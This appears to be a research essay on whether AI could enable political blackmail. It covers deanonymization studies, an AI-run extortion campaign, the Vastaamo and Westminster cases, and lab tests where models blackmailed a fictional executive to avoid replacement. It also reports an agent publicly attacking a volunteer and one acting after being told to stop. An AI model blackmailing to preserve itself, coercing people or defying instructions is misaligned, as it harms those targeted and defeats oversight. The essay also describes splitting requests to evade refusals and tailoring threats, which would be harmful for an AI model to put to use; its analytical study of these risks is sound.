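Human readers would cost far more. At 30 seconds per email, one person would need 2,500 hours to read 300,000 emails, and reading the mail of everyone in Congress would take about 670 years of full-time work. Carlini and colleagues thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to help nation-states much, because states attempting sophisticated attacks already have the resources they need. That is convincing for a single target but less so for a whole legislature. A large agency could perhaps spare 670 analysts for a year, but it would have to trust all of them to spy on elected politicians and keep quiet about it. With AI, a handful of people could do the search without telling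 the rest of the agency. AI may therefore matter more to a small faction inside a state than to the state as a whole.

### How many officials have a secret worth obeying for

Carlini and colleagues did not try to estimate how many people have a secret they would obey a blackmailer to hide. They reported one affair among 150 employees, and the same rate in Congress would mean three or four. But a single case is very weak evidence about a rate. Even if the 150 had been a random sample of officials, the result would be compatible with rates from about one in 6,000 to one in 27, or between none and about 20 members of Congress.

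The Enron employees were not a random sample. The Library of Congress describes them as mostly senior managers and notes that the collection has no attachments. Some messages are missing because employees asked for their removal, as EDRM's *Still on Dial-Up*, which argues for retiring the collection, also points out. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* mentions further attempts to remove sensitive and private information. Employees with the most to hide had the most reason to request removals, so the collection may have lost its worst secrets before any model analyzed it.

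The emails also came from work accounts and date from 1999 to 2002. A politician's phone today probably holds much more intimate material. But politicians have had more than twenty years to learn from other people's leaked emails, and the careful ones may write very little down.

Not every secret would make an official obey. The trader's wife might already have known. A legislator in the same position might be about to retire, or might represent voters who don't care. If a search found something embarrassing about one in ten members of Congress, and one in five of those would change a vote to hide it, the group could coerce about 11 people. At the prices in the table, that would cost between $15,000 and $240,000 per person coerced, which is far more than a few dollars but easily affordable for a government.

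### What a mistake costs the blackmailer

Language models sometimes produce false information. Carlini and colleagues think this hardly matters to a criminal with many victims. If 1 per cent or 10 per cent of attempts fail because the information is false, the criminal loses the same share of the takings.

A political blackmailer could lose everything. An official who receives a threat about an affair that never happened has little to fear from reporting it. Let *e* be the share of threats that rest on a mistake and *s* the chance that a wrongly accused official reports the threat. If a group threatens *n* officials, and the mistakes and reports are independent of one another, the chance that no wrongly accused official reports it is

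(1 − *es*)ⁿ.

If 10 per cent of threats are mistaken and each official threatened by mistake has a one-in-two chance of reporting it, a group that threatens 20 officials has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding any such report. If it threatens 50, the chance is 8 per cent. Cutting the mistakes to 1 per cent raises these figures to 90 and 78 per cent. The calculation leaves out officials who do have something to hide but report the threat anyway.

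A fairly accurate search can still produce many mistakes if few people have a usable secret. If 5 per cent of Congress had one, a search that found 90 per cent of those cases but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other members would produce about 24 real finds and 25 false ones. If a group threatened everyone on the list, about half the threats would go to people who had no such secret.

A person could check all 49 files for false alarms in a week or two. The Enron researchers removed 198 false alarms by hand in the image test. Checking by hand is impractical for a criminal with a million victims, who can tolerate mistakes anyway, but practical for a group interested in one legislature. False alarms are therefore a weaker reason to doubt that AI would help political blackmailers than they first appear.

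The check would miss some mistakes because a stranger reading someone's mail lacks much of the context that person's friends would have. A reader can confirm that two people arranged to meet for breakfast every week and that their messages sound flirtatious, but may still not know whether the flirting was a long-running joke or whether both spouses knew about it.

### Secrets in public data

The Enron study assumed that the attacker had already broken into the victim's computer. Research published in 2026 tested how much AI can learn about people without any stolen data.

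In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that compiled profiles of 30 consenting academics from public sources, starting with only a name and an affiliation. Each profile cost less than $3. The most accurate version made about 96 claims per person, of which 93 per cent were correct. Human experts found only 15 facts per person, but all were correct. Each AI profile therefore contained about seven false claims, which a blackmailer would need to remove. Academics leave unusually full public records, and few of the facts in those records would embarrass anyone.

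Anonymous accounts are more promising for a blackmailer, because people use them to say things they would not say under their own names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the direct identifiers from the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. AI agents then tried to identify the users, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. They named 226 (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to identify than most people who want to stay anonymous. In a test on 33 scientists who had given partly redacted interviews, the agents seem to have identified nine and got two wrong.

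Lermen and colleagues also used Reddit data to examine a case where only one account in 10,000 can be matched to a known person. They calculated that a system that answered only when it was confident could keep 90 per cent of its answers correct and still find about 9 per cent of the true matches. A political blackmailer might accept that result, since threatening the wrong person is much worse for them than missing most of the secrets.

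The newest models can sometimes recognise an author from a single piece of writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 15,000 confidential reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time, without web access or a list of candidates. People seem to be much worse at this kind of task. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), human researchers identified who had written anonymous papers 11 per cent of the time, while models did so 42 per cent of the time under the same conditions.

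Fable 5.2 also correctly identified the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, and behind 69 per cent of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. When it stated a confidence of at least 25 per cent, it was right 87 per cent of the time. Only 0.3 per cent of all its answers were wrong and given with at least 80 per cent confidence. A blackmailer who had the username would still have to connect the account to an official.

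Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified none of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Politicians should be easy to recognise because they publish a great deal, although their staff write much of it. A model that learned a senator's style from speeches might have learned the speechwriter's style instead.

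An unmasked account is also weaker material for blackmail than a stolen email. The evidence may be little more than a model's assessment that two pieces of writing have the same author, which an official can deny. Anyone else with a few dollars can also run the same search, so the blackmailer can't keep the secret exclusive. A stolen mailbox avoids both problems if only one group has it, but that group must be able to steal it.

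## AI systems that make the threat, in a 2025 extortion campaign and in laboratory tests

Sceptics expect the work of handling victims to limit political coercion, however easy it becomes to find secrets. Criminals have already used AI for part of that work, though mostly to get money.

### Seventeen organisations in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them.

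Claude did much of the work at every stage. It looked for weak points in the victims' networks, helped break in, and sorted thousands of stolen personal, medical and financial records. It then used each victim's financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note that quoted figures from them and mentioned regulations the victim might have broken. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties for delay, and gave each victim a separate contact address. A sample note that Anthropic reconstructed threatens to send the files to regulators, competitors and newspapers, and promises to delete them on payment.

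The criminal supplied the aims, a file of preferred methods and a cover story about being an authorised security tester. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He thought one person could now do what might once have taken a skilled team.

But in the case study, Anthropic does not describe how the victims were handled after they received the threats. Somebody had to read their replies, judge whether they were stalling and decide what to do when a deadline passed. Anthropic also does not say whether anyone paid.

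Claude also drew up "profit plans" listing ways to make money from each theft, including extorting the individuals whose data the criminal had stolen. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a plan for an organisation with wealthy donors, the model suggests threatening the largest donors with disclosure of their gifts, and sets a price range for each person. This is close to the scheme that worries writers on political coercion, since the model starts with a mass of records and picks out people who might pay for silence. But the plan recommends starting with the organisation, and Anthropic does not report that the criminal threatened the donors.

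### What people still did in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for demanding payment not to leak data, stole more than a terabyte from a technology company and posted stolen material on a public website to pressure the company to pay. In a separate case, a Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes from another victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data.

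AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, did nearly all the technical work in some of these thefts, but people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic concluded that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. That fits the earlier argument that a secret doesn't give its holder more leverage because it was cheap to find.

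Two other cases involved political data. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, think tanks and media. The activist stole donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Some of this could have been used for blackmail, but the activist instead built a dark-web search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. Publishing the data was enough to hurt the movement and did not require managing blackmail victims.

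A Russian espionage group also used Claude while copying private WhatsApp conversations in bulk, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic reports no blackmail in either case, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, because the company sees what people do with Claude and may not see what they do with the data afterwards.

A much smaller case from Delhi shows the kind of contact with a victim that a blackmailer may still handle personally. IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026) gives the police account. A man allegedly sent a 19-year-old woman an AI-altered image of herself and demanded 30,000 rupees to delete it. Her family paid. Months later he returned, and she paid another 10,000. He then asked for more money and for the contact details of other young women. She refused, he kept threatening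 her, and she went to the police.

The image was fake, so this was not blackmail over a true secret. The woman may also have gone to the police because the demands never stopped, regardless of what was demanded. But her refusal fits the decision rule, because betraying other women may have been worse for her than paying again, even though it would have cost no money. A political blackmailer also asks for something other than money, which an official may find harder to give.

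### The executive's affair

In these cases, people wanted the threats made, but Anthropic has also tested whether a model would make one on its own initiative. For *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, its researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the main blackmail test, they told each model to serve American interests. The firm's emails revealed that a new executive, Kyle, would replace the model at five o'clock that day with one that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

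The researchers never suggested blackmail to the models. They ran the test 100 times per model, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened Kyle in 96 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. When the replacement had the same goals as the current model, the rate for Claude Opus 4 fell only to 86 per cent, while GPT-4.1 made no threats. No model blackmailed Kyle when it faced no replacement and no conflict over goals.

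Some models simply revealed the secret. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about the affair while posing as an automated security system, and in another Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company. Either message might have distracted or discredited Kyle, but it also gave away the secret the model could have used to threaten him.

The scenario was contrived, as critics have said. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also adjusted the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They acknowledged all this and said they wanted to find failures of safety training before they appeared in real use, where they knew of no such case. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later explained that the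 team wanted "results that are visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib accepted that many of the models would probably have tried persuasion first if the emails had not ruled it out. But he pointed out that companies often replace their models, so real systems may also have few options.

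The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This suggests that suspecting a test made the model less likely to blackmail him, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

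Even a perfectly realistic version of the test would not show whether blackmail works, because the researchers scored the model's message and Kyle did not exist. The demand was also unusually easy to check, since the model would still be running after five o'clock only if Kyle had given in. But he could switch it off the next morning. To avoid shutdown, the model would have to keep him frightened for as long as he had that power, and the test ended before this problem arose.

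At least one AI agent has since tried to coerce a real person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to a widely used programming library. The agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Like the models that exposed Kyle's affair, it published first, so it had less left to threaten him with.

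### Newer and smaller models

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an April 2026 study, repeated the test involving Kyle's affair on seven small models that anyone can download. Three never blackmailed him, and the others did so in 3 to 28 per cent of runs. The researchers then told five of the models to use personal information if it helped, adding that "all strategies are acceptable". The blackmail rate for one of them, Ministral 8B, rose from 18 to 68 per cent. Explicit safety instructions lowered it to 8 per cent.

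The tests with permissive instructions are the closest to what a human blackmailer would do, since a blackmailer would not wait for the model to produce a threat unprompted. Even without these instructions, Ministral 8B's written reasoning mentioned using the affair in 99 of 100 runs, although the model usually went on to send a polite email.

A sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, tested 22 models in May 2026. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never blackmailed Kyle, even with permissive instructions, but some leading open-weight models did so most of the time. The table gives blackmail rates without extra instructions.

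| Model | Open weights? | Blackmail rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 96% | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 79% | Anthropic |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 28% | *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0% | *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 99% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 71% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 95% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
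| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 0% | *From 8B to Frontier* |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 0% | *From 8B to Frontier* |

The improvement in Claude came from changes to its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools such as email. They think the model therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction.

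Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values cut the rate to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well and also improved the model's results on a broader audit.

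The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on Anthropic's test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and one other model on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training could improve the test result without improving behaviour elsewhere, so Haiku 4.5's zero is weak evidence of how it would act in other situations. Some newer models may also recognise that they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly did.

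### Keeping someone obedient

In *Industrial Scale Blackmail Thanks to Agentic AI*, the lawyer Richard Stevens thinks that AI could also direct the victims. He starts from an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which hackers use text messages to force several men to commit a series of crimes. He argues that an AI agent could set the deadlines, demand photographs as proof, send each new instruction once the last was complete, and increase the pressure on anyone who hesitated, all for thousands of victims at once.

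Each of these tasks is plausible, but the story makes handling look easier than it would be with officials. The hackers give the men no time to think, and they release the men's secrets at the end even though the men obeyed. An official being coerced for a year would have time to consult a lawyer, confess to a spouse or go to the police. Publishing the secrets of people who had obeyed would also give the group's other victims a reason to stop obeying.

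There is some indirect evidence that AI can help sustain a long relationship with a victim. Anthropic found a service on the messaging app Telegram, with more than 10,000 users a month, that used Claude and other models to write emotionally persuasive messages for the different stages of a romance scam. People still ran the scams themselves. The comparison with blackmail is limited, because victims who believe they are in love look forward to messages that a blackmail victim would dread.

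A Russian-run influence operation in the Central African Republic automated another part of handling, checking whether people do as they are told. According to Anthropic, its operator used Claude to write contracts requiring radio staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, then to score their articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss. A similar system could score a legislator's speeches and votes every day. But the radio staff had jobs to lose and knew what their employer wanted, so the case does not show that AI could manage someone who was obeying out of fear and looking for a way out.

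### A payment, a vote and a quiet favour

A criminal can easily check that a Bitcoin payment has arrived and then move on to the next victim. Political compliance is sometimes harder to check. Anyone can look up how a legislator voted in a public roll call, but a blackmailer who asks an official to slow down an investigation may never know whether the official did so, because investigations often slow down anyway.

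This gives the official a third option besides obeying and refusing, which is to pretend. Let *m* be the chance that the blackmailer detects the pretence. Suppose that pretending costs nothing and that an official who gets caught faces the same risk of exposure as one who refused. In the earlier notation, the official then expects to lose

*L*[*q*₂ + *m*(*q*₁ − *q*₂)]

by pretending, and *C* + *q*₂*L* by really obeying. Obeying is cheaper only when

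*mL*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) > *C*.

In the starting case, *L*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) was 30 and *C* was 20. The legislator obeys if the blackmailer is certain to detect someone who only pretends to obey, but not if the chance of detection is below two thirds. When that chance is one half, the legislator's expected loss is 50 units from refusing, 40 from obeying and 35 from pretending.

A public vote is therefore easier to enforce than a secret favour, but it may also harm the official more, because colleagues, reporters and voters can see it too and may ask why a legislator suddenly changed position. If a quiet favour harms the official by only 10 units, the blackmailer can enforce it with a chance of detection just above one third. The best demands for a blackmailer are probably public acts that need little explanation, such as an abstention on a minor bill or a vote that the official was already considering.

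AI could raise *m* if the group still had access to the official's messages. A model could check whether the official had really told an aide to delay the investigation or had only claimed to. However, the official would learn from the threat that somebody had obtained private data, and a sensible official would then change phones and passwords and stop writing about the matter. After the first threat, the group may therefore lose the access it needs to check compliance. A government or a company that runs the official's email service would be harder to shut out.

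### Whether refusals would stop a small group

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusals. The criminal in the 2025 campaign did so by claiming to be a security tester. In the 2026 cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but was less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. Claude also refused a request from a user linked to China's security services, but when the user tried again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens to put under control. Anthropic reports both cases as partial failures of its safeguards.

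Political blackmail would be easy to split up in the same way. A request to summarise a mailbox, describe someone's closest relationships or track a legislator's votes may look innocent on its own. The request to write the threat is the most suspicious, but the group needs the least help with that step, because someone who wants to threaten a dozen officials can write the letters themselves.

A group that uses AI for political coercion may be in more danger from the AI company's monitoring than from the model's refusals. Anthropic bans accounts it catches being misused and in some cases shares information with the authorities. A gang that is after money can open new accounts, but people running a political scheme have more to fear from being reported.

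The model might even expose the scheme. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In one run, it passed the evidence to a lawyer and later warned investors, although he had told it to stop acting. In other runs, it helped him cover up the payment. A blackmailer who replaces human accomplices with AI agents may therefore still risk being reported, at least with some models.

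Open-weight models may also refuse or misbehave, but no company can monitor or ban a group that uses them. Even when a company can ban a user, the ban may achieve little once a system is running. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards and could produce a dossier on any phone number. The finished version used local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

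A group that already had officials' data would lose little time if commercial models refused to help, because open-weight models, which it could download, can already sort messages and draft threats. A group that needed help breaking into well-defended systems might have to wait some months for open-weight models to catch up with commercial ones.

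## The Vastaamo case, in which thousands were threatened at once

Anthropic's tests of blackmail by AI ended when the model sent its threat, so they couldn't show whether a victim would pay. The Vastaamo case predates today's language models, but it provides a rare count of both threats and payments. In October 2020, a blackmailer threatened nearly 28,000 people in Finland, and a court later established how many of them paid. Katja Grace's puzzle about missing blackmail is hard to solve without such counts, because nobody knows how many threats succeed in private.

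### From a stolen database to 28,000 emails

Vastaamo was a private company that provided psychotherapy across Finland. It had treated nearly 50,000 people, including children. Its patients included people who wanted help with their studies or a relationship, as well as people who were suicidal. Some of the therapists' notes recorded little more than the visit, while others described the patient's condition and treatment in detail.

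Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R23 3965* (2024), the district court's judgment in the case, describes the theft. From November 2017 to March 2019, outsiders could open Vastaamo's patient database over the internet without a password. On 26 November 2018, an intruder connected to it for less than four minutes and copied the records of about 33,000 patients. The intruder held this intimate information for 22 months without the patients' knowledge. Vastaamo learned of the theft only on 28 September 2020, when the intruder emailed its chief executive.

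Two days after that first email, the intruder demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth about €366,000, to keep the records private. Vastaamo refused and went to the police the same day. Detectives took over the correspondence and paid the intruder 0.1 bitcoin to trace where the money went.

On 21 October the blackmailer, who called himself ransom_man, put the records of 100 patients on a hidden website. He promised to add another 100 every day until the company paid, and he did so the next day. On 23 October, instead of the next batch, he mistakenly uploaded the main user's entire home directory from his server, including the patient database. The file stayed online for an hour and 41 minutes. The police and a cybersecurity company each downloaded part of it, but the court knew of nobody who had obtained the whole database.

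On 24 October he turned to the patients themselves, demanding €200 in bitcoin within 24 hours or €500 within three days. He threatened to publish the records of anyone who did not pay.

The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* puts the publication of the records after many patients had refused to pay. But the judgment puts the publication before the refusals, which helps explain why so many patients refused.

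### Twenty payments

Twenty patients paid, which is one for every 1,400 email addresses, or 0.07 per cent. The district court convicted the blackmailer of 20 completed extortions and 20,745 attempts against patients, which would make the share 0.10 per cent. Each email gave a different Bitcoin address, so investigators could in principle count the payments without relying on embarrassed victims to admit paying.

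Even if all twenty paid the higher price, the blackmailer received only €10,000 from them. To match what he had demanded from the company, he would have needed €200 from each of 1,830 people, about 6.5 per cent of those he wrote to.

About 24,000 people filed criminal complaints with the police, according to Newsday, or some 1,200 for every person who paid. Some may have been complaining more about the theft than the threat, and a few may have both paid and complained.

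Not everyone who was sent the email actually chose whether to pay. Some messages must have gone to junk folders or abandoned accounts, and many people would have struggled to buy bitcoin for the first time within a day. But even if only one recipient in ten could have paid, just 0.7 per cent of those people did.

The botched upload led the police to the blackmailer's servers and then to Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finnish hacker with an earlier conviction for similar crimes. He had converted the detectives' 0.1 bitcoin into another cryptocurrency and back, but the court found it highly probable that the money had ended up in his bank account. Kivimäki denied everything. In April 2024 the court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison.

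In February 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal upheld all of Kivimäki's convictions and raised his sentence to six years and 11 months, MTV Uutiset reported. That was one month short of the maximum, because he had agreed to compensate some of the victims. The sentence became final on 13 July, when the Supreme Court refused to hear his case, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). He was already free by then, because the appeal court had released him in September 2025 after a long time in custody. The police issued a wanted notice, and his lawyer thought he was abroad. Prosecutors have also charged a man living in Estonia with helping in the attempt to extort the company, MTV Uutiset reported.

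### Why paying bought so little

Under the decision rule, a target yields when obeying would reduce the expected harm from exposure by more than the harm that obeying itself would cause. For the patients, the harm of obeying was mostly the loss of a sum in euros, so we can use the rule to estimate roughly how little they trusted the blackmailer. The table shows how much a payment would have to reduce the chance of exposure to be worth making.

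| What secrecy is worth to the patient | Reduction needed to justify paying €200 | Reduction needed to justify paying €500 |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 20 percentage points | 50 percentage points |
| €10,000 | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| €50,000 | 0.4 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

Many patients would surely have given thousands of euros to keep their therapy notes private. If so, their refusal to pay suggests they thought paying would make almost no difference. They may also have considered drawbacks that the table leaves out, such as the trouble of buying bitcoin, the likelihood of a second demand and their disgust at rewarding the blackmailer.

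They had good reason to doubt him. By 24 October he had published the records of about 300 patients to put pressure on the company, without first offering those patients a chance to pay. This suggested that a patient's records could be published whether or not the patient was willing to pay. If he had published the records of patients because they refused to pay, he might have frightened others into paying.

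Publishing real records proved that he had them and was willing to release them, but it also made exposure look likely whether or not a patient paid. Reid Pauly described this assurance dilemma in coercion between states. Here it affected people who had no part in the original dispute.

The botched upload gave patients less reason to pay him, because they could not know who else had copied their records. A file of notes on at least 2,000 patients did appear on other dark-web sites. Suppose a patient values secrecy at €3,000 and, before any leak, would have expected payment to cut the chance of exposure by 50 percentage points. Paying would then have been worth €1,500. If the patient now thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the notes will come out anyway, payment can help only in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, so its value falls to a tenth of that, or €150, which is less than the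 ransom.

A leak can therefore destroy most of a blackmailer's leverage even if few people have seen the secret. If the target believes the secret will probably get out anyway, the target has little reason to pay, even if the blackmailer would keep his word.

A promise to delete data is hard to trust, even from a legitimate business. In 2015 hackers stole the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs, and later published them. The records included details that customers had paid the company to delete.

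The Finnish patients could also work out that thousands of others had received the emails, because Vastaamo had announced the breach three days before they went out. Being exposed along with 33,000 others is probably less humiliating than being exposed alone. Having sought therapy is also easier to admit to than most things people hide. The government promised emergency support, and charities and churches set up helplines.

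The court later ordered that the victims' identities stay secret and heard some evidence in closed session. These protections came too late to influence anyone's decision in October 2020, but they show that a victim can report a blackmailer without making the secret public.

The case cannot show how much each of these things mattered, because almost everyone received the same demand at the same time, after the same leak and news reports. The 28,000 emails are closer to one test of a badly run scheme than to 28,000 separate tests of blackmail.

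### What AI could have improved

The blackmailer looked for politicians among the patients. According to the district court, early on 21 October he spent a little over two minutes searching their files for parts of the Finnish words for paedophile, politics and member of parliament. Over the next two days he also looked for famous people, police officers and the interior ministry. He then posted the email addresses of police officers who had been patients on a dark-web forum. The only demands listed in the charges against him were for money, so he seems to have used the officers for publicity rather than asking them for favours.

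A keyword search would miss a legislator whose therapist had written only about "stress before the vote", but a language model could have read all the notes. If the notes on the 600,000 visits to Vastaamo averaged 500 tokens per visit, reading them with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $150 at December 2026 prices. The model could also have looked for patients' jobs, the people they were hiding things from and the secrets they seemed most afraid of having exposed.

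Choosing people with worse secrets might not have made this scheme succeed, though, because people have little reason to pay if they think their secrets will come out anyway. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people he wrote to, or 280, had a secret that could ruin them. Even if all twenty payers were in that group, only 7 per cent of it paid.

AI could also have made the emails more effective. Kivimäki asked everyone for the same amount, regardless of what was in their file or what they could afford. The criminal who used Claude against 17 organisations in 2025 adjusted his demands to each victim's finances, and a model could do the same for individuals. It could quote a patient's notes to show the threat was real, explain how to buy bitcoin and answer thousands of frightened replies at once. Some people who ignored the Finnish email, or could not work out how to pay, might have given in.

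Individual messages could also help the blackmailer by making victims more reluctant to show them to anyone. A patient could forward Kivimäki's standard demand to the police, or show it to a friend, and reveal little except that they had been in therapy. A message that quotes what the patient said about an affair gives the police better evidence, but the patient has to disclose the secret to report it.

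Better writing would not have made the blackmailer's promise of silence more believable. A model could not have persuaded patients that nobody had copied the database on 23 October, because he did not know whether anyone had. Nor could it prove that he would delete his own copy after they paid. He could have avoided the worst of these problems by not publishing anything, but that would have taken restraint more than technology. A careful AI agent might have prevented the botched upload, but he published the first two batches deliberately.

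AI would also do little to reduce the risk that somebody reports the threat, which grows with the number of people threatened. Tailoring the message to each person might make them less likely to report it, but the blackmailer could easily lose that advantage by using the saved labour to threaten more people.

A more patient blackmailer might have read the notes in 2019, chosen five or ten people in useful positions and approached them privately. Nobody else would have known about the theft, and no published records or news reports would have warned the targets that paying was pointless. AI would make the reading and choosing much easier. The failure of the mass emails is only weak evidence that this kind of scheme would fail.

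### From patients to officials

Officials differ from the patients in ways that could make them either less or more likely to give in. An official who changes a vote may betray allies, lose supporters and commit a crime, which could do far more harm than losing €200. All else being equal, officials should be even less willing to obey. But exposure could also end an official's career, and the secret may be much harder to forgive than a course of therapy. An official who is hiding a bribe also can't go to the police as easily as a patient who has done nothing wrong.

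The extortionist also demanded a single payment from each patient rather than years of obedience, though some patients may have expected another demand. The twenty who paid therefore provide no evidence about whether victims would keep complying for years. The refusals also don't show how an official would react to a blackmailer who had kept a secret for years and could cite that as a reason to trust him.

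If members of Congress paid at the same rate as victims in the Finnish case, a threatening email to all 535 voting members would produce about half a payment on average. This is a poor forecast of how legislators would behave, but it shows how much more effective mass threats would have to be before anyone could use them to control a legislature.

Tracing the 0.1 bitcoin that detectives sent helped to convict Kivimäki. A blackmailer who wants votes might receive no money, which would leave investigators no payment to trace. But the demand would give them another lead. If several legislators reported threats over the same bill, the police could start with the people who stood to gain from it.

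## Targets who comply, report or publish in Westminster and the Bezos case

Sceptics of political blackmail think officials would often report a threat, as thousands of Vastaamo patients did to the police, or publish the secret themselves. They also think a single official who did either could bring down the whole scheme. Cases involving the British Parliament and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, provide some evidence on this.

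### The messages from Charlie and Abi

On 23 September 2023, the opening day of the Liberal Democrats' conference in Bournemouth, someone calling himself M-xl began messaging men there on Grindr, a gay dating app. He asked for gossip about MPs and for compromising photos of other people. BBC News' *The Westminster honeytrap mystery is even stranger than we thought* reports that several of the men compared their messages in a bar that day and took M-xl for a journalist. Another man warned his friends in a group chat. M-xl seemed to be writing from north London and told one man his name was Charlie.

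M-xl also messaged men at the Labour conference a few weeks later, including an MP. That October, people in politics started getting WhatsApp messages from "Charlie" or "Abi", who claimed to know them. The messages seem to have stopped for some months and resumed in February 2024, mostly to politicians and political journalists. At least four people heard from Charlie or Abi on 11 March alone.

One of the Westminster targets was Zeffman, the BBC's chief political correspondent. In *How I was targeted in the Westminster honeytrap*, he recalls that Charlie wrote on a Sunday morning to say he missed seeing Zeffman around Westminster. Zeffman blocked him. A day later Abi wrote, claiming to have been an intern at Zeffman's old newspaper, and Zeffman blocked her too. He told his manager and stopped thinking about it.

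Others kept talking, and some received explicit images. At least two people reportedly sent pictures of themselves in return, according to AP. The news website Politico had identified six targets when it broke the story on 2 April 2024, according to Lawfare. A week later Heale put the number at 15 or more, and by November the BBC was reporting dozens.

### What William Wragg handed over

William Wragg was a Conservative MP who chaired a parliamentary committee and helped lead the party's group of backbenchers. In BBC News' *I felt enormous guilt, says ex-MP in honeytrap scandal*, he said that he started the conversation with Charlie himself, on Grindr, at the end of January 2024. They exchanged naked photos within hours. Charlie missed a date in a pub near Parliament and apologised the next day. Charlie later asked for the phone numbers of other men who worked in Parliament, and gave Wragg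 two minutes to send them.

Wragg sent about a dozen. Charlie had told some of his targets that he used to work for Wragg, and Wragg agreed to say it was true.

Wragg's accounts of why he did so differ a little. In April he told The Times he was scared because the man had "compromising things on me", according to BBC News' *William Wragg*. In November he said Charlie had never explicitly threatened him, though "I certainly felt a threat", and that he had also wanted to please Charlie. The BBC knew of no target whom the sender had explicitly blackmailed. Wragg's case is therefore better evidence about leverage than about blackmail in the strict sense.

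Wragg's decision fits the decision rule fairly well. The photos could do him a lot of harm, and a few phone numbers must have seemed little to give up, especially with two minutes to think. But sending the numbers gave him a worse secret, because he had now helped a stranger reach his colleagues.

Wragg had announced in 2022 that he would not stand again, so he was not protecting his seat. Under the model of repeated blackmail, a departing official is a poor target. His departure matters less to someone who only wants a dozen phone numbers, which nobody can take back once they are sent.

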